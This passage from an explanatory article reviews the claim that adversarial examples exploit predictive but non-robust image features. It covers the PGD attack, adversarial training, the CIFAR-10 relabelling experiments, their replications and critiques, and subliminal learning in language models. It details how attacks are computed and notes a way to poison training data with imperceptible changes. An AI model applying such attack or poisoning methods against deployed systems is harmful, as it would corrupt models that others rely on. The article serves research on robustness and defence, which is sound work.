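# Non-robust but predictive features, and the claim that adversarial examples are features

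## What makes a feature predictive, robust or recognizable?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations often work by changing patterns that people cannot perceive but that predict the correct class in ordinary photographs.

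The background to this claim is image classification, the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. A neural network uses millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn that list into a score for every class, and picks the class with the highest score. During training, a function called the loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the known labels of a collection of pictures. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and by how much. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Researchers judge the result on test pictures that they kept out of training.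 Standard training aims only at predicting the right label, so any pattern that helps predict the label is useful.

This research often uses two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton created CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes it a list of 3,072 numbers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet had 14,197,122 labelled images, and the annual contest they describe used 1,000 of its categories. Ilyas and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10 and with Restricted ImageNet, a subset that groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, including dog, bird and insect.

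### How an attack finds an adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, every image was classified as "ostrich". Random changes are much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, about half the digits were still classified correctly after random noise made them hardly readable, but none were after deliberately chosen changes about one sixteenth as large.

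Most attacks today use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as the usual test. PGD uses gradients as training does, but it changes the picture instead of the model's parameters, and it raises the loss instead of lowering it.

1. Start from the original image plus a small random change.
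2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each of its numbers whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse.
3. Move every number by a small fixed amount α in the harmful direction.
4. Wherever a number has strayed further from its original value than the attack allows, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2.

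One round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of 2 units each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8. Seven steps could move a value by 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the right one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had earlier used a single step as large as the limit allows, which takes less computation but is a weaker attack.

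The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed under a chosen measure of distance. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the usual budgets as 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value move by about 3% of its range. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single value move by half its range, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by about 0.9% each. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget.

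Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Before each update of the parameters, the program runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, and it then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where δ is a change within the budget and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. That second figure is its robust accuracy, which always refers to a stated attack and budget. The field has moved on since 2017, though the gap has not closed. At the same budget the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, while the best standard model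 reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. Standard models have essentially no robustness to set against their higher accuracy: in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, with an L2 budget of 0.5, a standard network fell from 95.25% to 0.0%, and an adversarially trained one from 90.83% to 70.90%.

### Explanations before 2019

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling would almost never hit. Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, together with overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its particular training sample. But Szegedy's group had already found that many of their altered images also fooled networks of a different design, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of images. This effect, called transfer, is hard to explain by accidents of one sample. Some researchers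 still blamed overfitting. Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the region where the training images lie, and can pass very close to the images outside that region.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n. The effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands, while the change to each input stays at ε. The success of their one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear, supported this explanation. Later direct measurements were evidence against it, at least as a complete explanation.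 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the many linear pieces that make up a typical network and found considerable nonlinearity even close to an image, with more of it in the attack's direction than in a random one.

In a third family of explanations, adversarial examples result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied one artificial dataset and proved a bound relating any model's error rate to the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake. On that dataset, even a small rate of ordinary error puts a mistake close to a typical input. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this kind of geometry cannot fully explain adversarial examples in photographs, since adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers on them.

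Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation of adversarial examples since. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that there is "no widely accepted explanation", and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a new one based on high dimension. Ilyas and colleagues looked for the cause in the information that the training data contain, whereas their predecessors had mostly looked in the model or in the geometry of its inputs.

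### What counts as useful and what counts as robust

Ilyas and colleagues stated their definitions for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It might express how furry the image looks, or it might be a weighted sum of all the pixels with no name in any language. They rescale each feature so that over the whole dataset its average is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

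E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. So if dogs are +1 and cats are −1, a feature is useful when it tends to be above its average for dogs and below it for cats. The best possible score is 1, and a feature unrelated to the label scores 0. A feature with a negative score becomes useful when its sign is reversed.

The definition of a robust feature adds an attacker. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

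E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that the budget permits, and "inf" picks the lowest value any of them can produce. For each image, the attacker makes the permitted change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label, and the feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker within the budget can cancel or reverse the correlation.

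In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the total. For a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. The standard loss depends only on how well the weighted total agrees with the label on unmodified data, so it does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. Adversarial training does, because a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss. The definitions are loose, and Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that mixing a robust useful feature with a useless one can also meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

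### Ten thousand weak measurements

A feature can predict an object's class almost perfectly and still fail when the input changes slightly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a mathematical model. Suppose that each object comes with 10,000 independent measurements. Each measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 for objects of class +1 or −0.03 for objects of class −1. Because the standard deviation is more than thirty times the size of the mean, someone who guesses the class from the sign of one measurement is right only 51.2% of the time.

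The average of all 10,000 measurements is much more predictive than any one of them. Averaging n independent measurements divides their standard deviation by the square root of n, here 100, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around its mean of 0.03. The average has the wrong sign only if it deviates from its mean by at least three standard deviations, so the guess is right 99.9% of the time. After the rescaling the definitions require, the average has a usefulness of about 0.95, compared with 0.03 for any one measurement.

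Suppose an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.06, which is an L∞ budget. Such a shift is small compared with the scatter in a single measurement. But shifting all 10,000 measurements toward the other class moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The guess is then right only 0.1% of the time, and usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Random shifts of the same size would have almost no effect, because they mostly cancel and typically move the average by only 0.0006. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits, where heavy noise did less harm than a faint but coordinated change.

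The example also shows that whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift each measurement by at most 0.01, the average still gives the right class 97.7% of the time, so it counts as robust. It is no longer robust when the budget reaches 0.03.

Tsipras and colleagues also included one strong measurement, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the class in, say, 95% of cases. A shift of 0.06 hardly affects it. A model trained only for accuracy still relies on the 10,000 weak measurements, because together they give 99.9% accuracy rather than 95%. Adversarial training against shifts of that size makes only the strong measurement useful. Two models trained on separate samples will learn to use the same weak measurements, so the same shift causes errors in both, which is one possible reason adversarial examples transfer between models.

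As in Goodfellow's linear explanation, many small changes add up. But that explanation works for any large set of weights, sensible or not, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues every weight has a good statistical justification, and a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data would use those weights too. Photographs do not arrive as thousands of independent measurements, so the model shows only that non-robust but predictive features are possible. Experiments are needed to find out whether real images contain them.

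### Robust, perceptible, relevant

Neither formula refers to human perception. Yet Ilyas and colleagues, in their summary, call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and much of the later discussion, like them, does not clearly separate what an attacker can change, what people can see, and what people think should matter. The argument behind the "thus" is that researchers choose budgets to approximate changes that people do not notice, and if people cannot see a change that reverses a feature, they cannot have been using that feature.

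The argument depends on the budget, however, and the standard budgets are imperfect. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their most robust network within the 8/255 limit. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of attacked images. For example, a picture of a horse may no longer look like one. So an attack can stay within the budget and still change what people see. Conversely, a feature might survive every permitted change and still mean nothing to people.

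A feature can also be visible without seeming relevant to the label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then attacked it with changes of a quarter of the brightness range, which are easy to see. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the added pattern did not look to a human observer like it was related to 3s and 7s. Backgrounds are a more familiar example. The water around a ship is easy to see and predicts the label fairly well, but most people would say it is not what makes the thing a ship. In 2011, the organizers of the ImageNet contest added a task in which algorithms must also locate the object, to test whether they had learned its appearance "rather than its image context".

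A researcher can measure a feature's robustness with a model, a dataset and a limit on perturbation size. Finding out whether people can perceive the feature takes experiments on people, and whether it is relevant depends on what they take the label to mean. The 2019 experiments test robustness directly. The demand that a model use only features people recognize concerns perception and relevance, so it needs separate evidence.

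## Can a network learn from patterns people cannot see?

To test their claim, Ilyas and colleagues made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained new networks on each using the standard method, and scored those networks on the ordinary test photographs with their true labels. A network can score well on this test only if it learned something from the altered images that also holds for ordinary photographs.

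Of the four versions, the robust and non-robust sets consist of images rebuilt from a trained network's internal features. The random-target and shifted-target sets consist of adversarial examples, each labeled with the attacker's chosen class. One photograph of a dog is enough to illustrate all four constructions, because in each a dog can end up labeled "cat".

### Rebuilding an image from a network's features

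Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a cat. The aim is to replace it with an image that keeps the features a particular network uses to recognize the cat, and in which no other feature predicts the label. Nobody can edit the features of a photograph directly, so the construction works on the pixels:

1. Feed the cat photograph, x, to the trained network and record its features g(x), the output of the second-to-last layer.
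2. Draw another photograph at random from the training set, whatever its class. In this example it shows a dog.
3. Compute the distance ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ between the two sets of features, where z is the current version of the dog photograph.
4. Change z by a small step that reduces this distance, keeping every brightness value within the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times, then store the result with the label "cat".

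The program does this for every training image, starting from a new random photograph each time. There is no perturbation budget, so z may end up far from the original dog.

The resulting images form the robust set if an adversarially trained network supplies the features, and the non-robust set if a standard network does. With a standard network, the finished image still looks more like the dog than the cat, even though its last-layer features now resemble the cat's. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and only the images made with the adversarially trained network looked related to their labels.

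The starting photograph must be chosen independently of the label, because matching the last layer controls only the features that the network uses. The method assumes that all other features stay roughly as they were in the starting photograph. If the program started from another cat, those features would include patterns typical of cats, which would predict the label "cat" even though the network doesn't use them. If it started from the target photograph, the distance would already be zero and nothing would change. With a random start, leftover dog patterns appear under "cat" as often as under "ship" or "truck", so they don't help predict the label. In the notation of the definitions, E[y · f(x)] keeps its original value for the features the network uses and drops to about 0 for all others.

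Standard training on the two sets gave very different networks. The table compares them with networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images, at two L2 attack budgets.

| Training | Unmodified test images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
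| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust set was trained without any attacks, yet it withstood the weaker attack on nearly half the test images. Some researchers had suspected that parts of standard training, such as the network design or the method of updating the parameters, cause vulnerability. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) concludes that these cannot produce vulnerability on every dataset, since this network was trained with all of them and was still fairly robust.

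The gain in robustness held up when Ilyas and colleagues tested it with attacks of up to 2,500 steps and with a second type of attack. Accuracy at the smaller budget fell by no more than two points, but it is still far below the 82.48% of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall comes from the difference between rebuilt images and photographs, since the same kind of network scored 62.49% under attack on rebuilt versions of the test images and 48.27% on the real ones. Crawford and colleagues got a similar 84.5% on unmodified images and 42.2% under an L∞ attack of 3/255. At 8/255 the network trained on the robust set scored 2.0%, while their adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. Researchers have since disputed whether the robust set contains only robust features.

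The labels in the non-robust set look wrong to a person because the visible content of each image comes from a randomly chosen photograph. A network trained on these images nevertheless classified 87.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, and Crawford and colleagues reached 81.5%. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture (the arrangement of its layers) from the one that supplied the features, so the images are unlikely to just encode the first network's parameters.

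Despite its name, the non-robust set can also contain robust features. A standard network uses any feature that predicts the label, and the procedure copies everything in the network's last layer without limiting how much the image changes. To find out what a network can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues needed images connected to their labels only by a small perturbation.

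### Giving a dog the label "cat"

For the relabelled sets, they first trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer architecture, on the original images. They then ran PGD for 100 steps on each training image to make this network classify it as a chosen target class, such as "cat" for the dog. The L2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, small enough that the altered photograph still looks like the same dog. They labelled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network on these images alone.

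The two relabelled sets differ only in how the program picks each image's new label. For the random-target set, it draws at random from all the classes, including the image's own, so about one CIFAR-10 dog in ten keeps the label "dog". For the shifted-target set, it takes the next class in the list, returning to the first class after the last. Every dog gets the label "frog" on CIFAR-10 and "cat" on Restricted ImageNet, according to the class order in the documentation of robustness, the research group's software library.

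A small perturbation cannot remove a feature like a dog's muzzle. In the random-target set, the program chose the labels at random, so images with a muzzle carry every label equally often and the muzzle doesn't help predict the label. The label "cat" goes with whatever the attack added to make the first network classify the image as a cat. Robust and non-robust features are not perfectly separated, because an attack can also push robust features slightly toward the new label, a leak that Goh measured in 2019.

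In the shifted-target set, every dog from Restricted ImageNet is labeled "cat", so a muzzle perfectly predicts "cat" during training. A network that learns this rule will misclassify the dogs in the test photographs as cats. The patterns added by the attack also fit the training labels, and only they can lead the network to the right answer. If they are the same patterns that distinguish real cats, a network that learns them will recognize real cats in the test photographs. Engstrom and colleagues explained that they designed this set largely to deal with the leak, since slightly changing robust features cannot help much when those features strongly indicate the wrong class.

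### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

Networks trained on the relabelled images gave the following results on unmodified test photographs with their true labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. A network that followed only the visible rule in the shifted-target set would score close to zero. Both CIFAR-10 results are far above these levels.

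Guessing evenly among the classes of Restricted ImageNet gives 11% accuracy, but 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that make up those classes are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, a program that always answers "dog" is right about 58% of the time, which makes 64.4% less impressive. But training on the shifted-target set would not push a network toward that answer, because the only images labelled "dog" are insects, which account for about a tenth of the categories. Even if the network classified every other animal correctly, it had to recognize more than a third of the dogs to reach 64.4%, although every dog in its training set was labelled "cat".

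A control experiment supports the view that the network learned from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the shifted-target set for CIFAR-10 but computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter that network's output, so its perturbations should contain few non-robust patterns of the target class. A new network trained on this set scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted labels, which count dogs as frogs, so it had learned the visible rule. When the perturbations were computed against a standard network instead, the new network scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, and the remaining 40% of its answers matched neither.

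The same control for the random-target set gave 25.2%, well above chance. The network had still learned something from perturbations with few non-robust patterns, as one would expect if robust features leak. The random-target result alone is therefore weaker evidence than the shifted-target result, although its accuracy is higher.

The researchers also risked unintentionally tuning their networks to the CIFAR-10 test images. Normally they would tune on a held-out part of the training data, but here those images would have the wrong labels too. So they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that Recht and colleagues had collected independently. The network trained on the random-target set scored 55%, and the one trained on the shifted-target set scored 44%.

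### Replications

Other researchers have reproduced the main effect several times. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reported that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who were both sceptical at first, each wrote their own version of the relabelling experiments and obtained the effect. None of the invited commentators reported a failed replication.

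The size of the effect varies more for the shifted-target set than for the random-target set. In January 2026 Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the original 63.3%. With shifted targets they obtained 33.4%, ten points below the original. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had tried two kinds of perturbation and scored each resulting network by both rules:

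| Shifted-target set, CIFAR-10 | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |

In all three cases the network learned patterns from the perturbations that worked on real photographs, even though a visible cue predicted the training labels perfectly. Whether it learned more from the perturbations than from the visible cue depended on how the researchers made the perturbations. In Nakkiran's L∞ version, it learned more from the visible cue. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that non-robust features "can be preferred over robust ones". These figures support the claim that this can happen, but not that networks generally prefer non-robust features.

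The effect also appears in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five collections of small images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a network gains no advantage by always predicting the most common class. On PathMNIST, which contains microscope images of tissue, the network trained on relabelled images reached 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for ordinary training. On PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays, it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Networks trained this way also beat chance on the other three collections. Mouton's group concluded that such a network must be using non-robust features alone. But they did not run a shifted-target version, so it is unclear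 how much leaked robust features contributed.

### Why the same example fools different networks

Ilyas and colleagues also used the shifted-target set to test whether adversarial examples transfer because different networks rely on the same non-robust features. An architecture that readily learns the patterns used by the ResNet-50 that generated the set should do well when trained on it. When trained on ordinary images, that architecture should learn many of the same patterns, so the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should often fool it.

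"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested five architectures. The researchers trained one network of each architecture on the shifted-target set and measured its accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They then attacked the ResNet-50 and counted how often the resulting images also fooled a network of each architecture given standard training on the original data. The transferred examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the shifted-target set. The pattern also held when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the specific wrong class the attacker wanted.

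The correlation covers only five architectures and could have other causes. Some architectures may resemble the ResNet-50 more closely and share its faults. But shared faults unrelated to real cats and dogs would increase transfer without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs, and here both rose together. Nakkiran's measurements fit the same pattern, although he compared only two kinds of attack. His ordinary L2 examples transferred better than his L∞ examples, making a freshly trained network give the intended wrong answer 82.5% of the time, compared with 52.1%. Training on the L2 examples also gave higher accuracy on the true labels, 33.2% compared with 23.7%.

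### From the scores to the claim about adversarial examples

The relabelling experiments rule out the idea that adversarial examples come only from meaningless patterns learned by overfitting. Suppose the first network had overfitted and come to associate "cat" with a pattern that is no more common in real cats than in real dogs. An attack could add this pattern to a dog and get the answer "cat". A second network trained on such images would learn the same association, but the pattern would be useless on the test photographs, so the network would do no better than chance. Engstrom and colleagues made this argument in their reply. Since the second network does much better than chance, ordinary PGD attacks must often change patterns that predict the class. Standard training rewards the model for using those patterns, so reducing overfitting or repairing other faults in the model will not be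 enough to remove adversarial examples.

Nakkiran noticed that the shifted-target result also implies a way to sabotage training data. In the original experiment on CIFAR-10, a dog perturbed toward "frog" is labelled "frog", and the network learns to recognize real frogs. If someone perturbs the dog in the same way but keeps its correct label, the network learns to associate the faint frog patterns with "dog" and classifies real frogs as dogs. Since class names don't affect training, the success rate should be the same. By the 2019 figures, an attacker who could make imperceptible changes to every training image could leave all the labels correct and still produce a network that gives the neighbouring class 43.7% of the time.

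It is harder to say how much an ordinary network depends on these patterns. The network that reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10 had almost nothing else to learn from. In a normally trained network, robust and non-robust features can both point to the correct answer in the same photograph, so the 63.3% does not mean that non-robust features supply two thirds of its accuracy. The perturbed images may also be unusually effective training data. The attack adjusts each one until the first network strongly predicts the target class, so the faint cat patterns in a perturbed image of a dog may be more concentrated than in any photograph of a cat.

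Ilyas and colleagues wrote that their findings do not exclude other causes of adversarial examples, and Engstrom and colleagues repeated in their reply that faults in a model can produce them too. They also denied that the dataset is the only cause. A given architecture may be unable to learn a pattern that is present in the photographs and predicts the label.

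## Could something else explain the result?

The argument from the relabelling experiments is that a network that has seen only perturbed dogs labelled "cat" learns to recognize real cats, so the perturbations must contain non-robust features of cats. In 2019 two critics suggested that the perturbations might instead contain faint robust features, or that the new network might be copying the one used to create the perturbations. Researchers later proved that certain simple kinds of network must learn from perturbations, and another group described the experiment geometrically, without referring to features.

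### Faint robust features

An attack strengthens the features that lead the first network to classify an image as "cat", and these include robust features as well as non-robust ones. A dog perturbed toward "cat" may therefore become very slightly more cat-shaped. The change would be too small for a person to see, but a network trained on 50,000 such images might learn from it.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrated this leakage with a single feature, f(x), equal to +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Their attack can move the feature by 0.1, which cannot change its sign, so the feature is robust. The assigned label, y, is +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". If the labels are random, the average of y · f(x) is 0 before the attack. The attack moves the feature 0.1 toward the assigned label in every image, so the average rises to 0.1. That is a tenth of the feature's original usefulness, but it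 favors the correct class. If every dog is instead labeled "cat" and every cat "dog", the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so the feature still strongly favors the wrong class. The shifted-target set therefore gives stronger evidence than the random-target set.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much the leak could contribute. To get features whose robustness he could prove, he took them from a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. It has ten features, one per class, and each is a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving an image by an L2 distance of ε changes such a sum by at most ε times the L2 norm of its weights, which limits the effect of any attack of that size. At ε = 0.25, each feature remained useful for its class, and no attack could change the classifier's answer on at least 80% of the test images. Goh then trained a new linear classifier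 on the relabelled images, using only these ten numbers per image, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

On the random-target set this classifier reached 23.5%, so robust features do leak. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but in the final version of the paper Ilyas and colleagues give 63.3% for the random-target set on CIFAR-10. They report 87.9% for the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet and 87.68% for the non-robust set, so Goh probably either mixed up the total with one of these or took it from an earlier draft. The lower total makes the leak more important. Guessing gives 10%, so the ten features account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter, compared with about a sixth if the total were 88%.

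Goh called 23.5% a weak lower bound, since features from a robust deep network might recover more. The control experiment of Ilyas and colleagues reached 25.2% accuracy with perturbations from an adversarially trained network, which gives a rough idea of how much more. Those perturbations should carry as much robust signal as the budget allows, whereas an attack on a standard network presumably uses less of its budget on robust features. This suggests that the true leak is not far above Goh's figure, although the two tests differ too much for a firm conclusion.

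Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on the shifted-target set, below chance. The robust features had lowered its accuracy, as expected from the cat and dog example. Goh found no evidence of leakage on this set and thought it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the 43.7%.

His test leaves two small gaps. He certified the features for changes of up to 0.25, but the attack on CIFAR-10 could use 0.5 and so might have reversed them. The below-chance score means that it did not reverse them overall. The second gap comes from having ten classes instead of two. CIFAR-10 lists most of its animals next to each other, so moving each label one place along the list swaps an animal label for a vehicle label, or the reverse, in only two classes. A network could still learn from visible shapes that "frog" is the label of an animal. But a network that could tell animals from vehicles perfectly, and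 guessed among the six animals or four vehicles, would be only 20% accurate. Leakage is therefore a serious objection to crediting the full 63.3% to non-robust features, but a weak objection to the claim that they are enough to learn from.

### Copying the first network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left out the perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 for two passes through CIFAR-10, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs. He then used this network to label all 50,000 training photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained from scratch on these unmodified photographs with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

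Wallace also trained a network to recognize handwritten digits using only pictures of clothing. First, a network that classified 99.1% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly assigned a digit to every training image in the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, labeling one dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these images and labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. The figure rose to 94.5% when Wallace adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing images to match those of the digits.

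Wallace explains the result as distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the answers of a trained "teacher". Even the teacher's wrong answers carry information about what it has learned. If it labels a horse on grass "frog", it probably associates green with frogs, and a student that learns the same association will classify some real frogs correctly. A trained network likewise helped create every image-label pair in the relabelled sets. Wallace concluded that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a special case of learning from prediction errors, which does not require perturbations.

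In his smallest example, Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then made adversarial examples from the points and trained a second network on those. The second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Since random labels contain no pattern, part of the first network's boundary must have leaked to the second through the adversarial examples. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points the first had memorized, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested on new photographs.

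Engstrom and colleagues accepted much of this. The horse on grass is their own example, and the original paper had already described its rebuilt datasets as a form of distillation. They distinguished copying a teacher's parameters from copying its features. Copying parameters could not explain their results, because students with other architectures also learned. Copying features, they wrote, was their own hypothesis, since a student that copied useless features would not have been useful.

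Later work on language models gives this distinction more weight. In *subliminal learning*, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), this succeeds mainly when the two models start from the same parameters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher has ten outputs for digits and twenty extra ones, and the student learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of pure noise. In a similar digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora's *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the training steps that copy the extra outputs also tend, weakly but consistently, to move the student toward the teacher's trait. Students can therefore inherit abilities without any relevant pattern in the data. But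 this depends heavily on shared starting parameters, which a student with a different architecture cannot share with its teacher.

A harder version of Wallace's objection is that a student might reconstruct the teacher's whole decision rule, including the robust parts, from enough examples of any kind whose labels match the teacher's predictions. The student would then do well on photographs even if the perturbations contained nothing useful. This is realistic for a linear classifier, which can be recovered from slightly more labelled points than it has input values. Engstrom and colleagues replied that deep networks have far too much capacity for that, and noted that Milli and colleagues had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise. Their better argument cites a set of adversarial examples by Nakkiran that teach a student nothing useful even though their labels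 match the teacher's predictions, which shows directly that agreement with the teacher is not enough.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Wallace described how information reaches the second network, and Ilyas and colleagues described what that information must be if it works on new photographs. But his experiments do not show that the information is non-robust. The wrong labels were the early network's predictions on the photographs, so visible similarities, such as a green background, can connect image and label. Wallace is right that a network can learn from mislabelled data without perturbations, but in the random-target set only the perturbation connects image and label.

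### Proofs for simple networks

Neither critic explained why a perturbation should contain class information. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) gave the first proof that it does, for a network with one hidden layer and two classes. The proof assumes that training runs indefinitely in very small steps and that the training images are nearly orthogonal. Two images x and z are orthogonal if ⟨x, z⟩, the sum of the products of their corresponding pixel values, is 0.

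Under these assumptions an earlier theorem by Frei and colleagues applies. Although the network is not linear, its answer for a new image z always has the same sign as

Σ λₙ yₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩,

where xₙ is a training image, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1) and λₙ is a positive weight. Each training image counts toward its own label in proportion to its similarity to z. The most effective attack on this rule adds or subtracts one fixed pattern u, which is the sum of all λₙyₙxₙ scaled to length 1. A perturbation is therefore a faint blend of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

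The main step of the proof concerns the second network. Write tₙ for the target label that the attacker assigns to image n. The perturbed image is xₙ + ε tₙ u, and the second network's answer for z has the sign of a sum like the first, now over perturbed images and target labels. One term of it, apart from its weight, is

tₙ ⟨xₙ + ε tₙ u, z⟩ = tₙ ⟨xₙ, z⟩ + ε ⟨u, z⟩.

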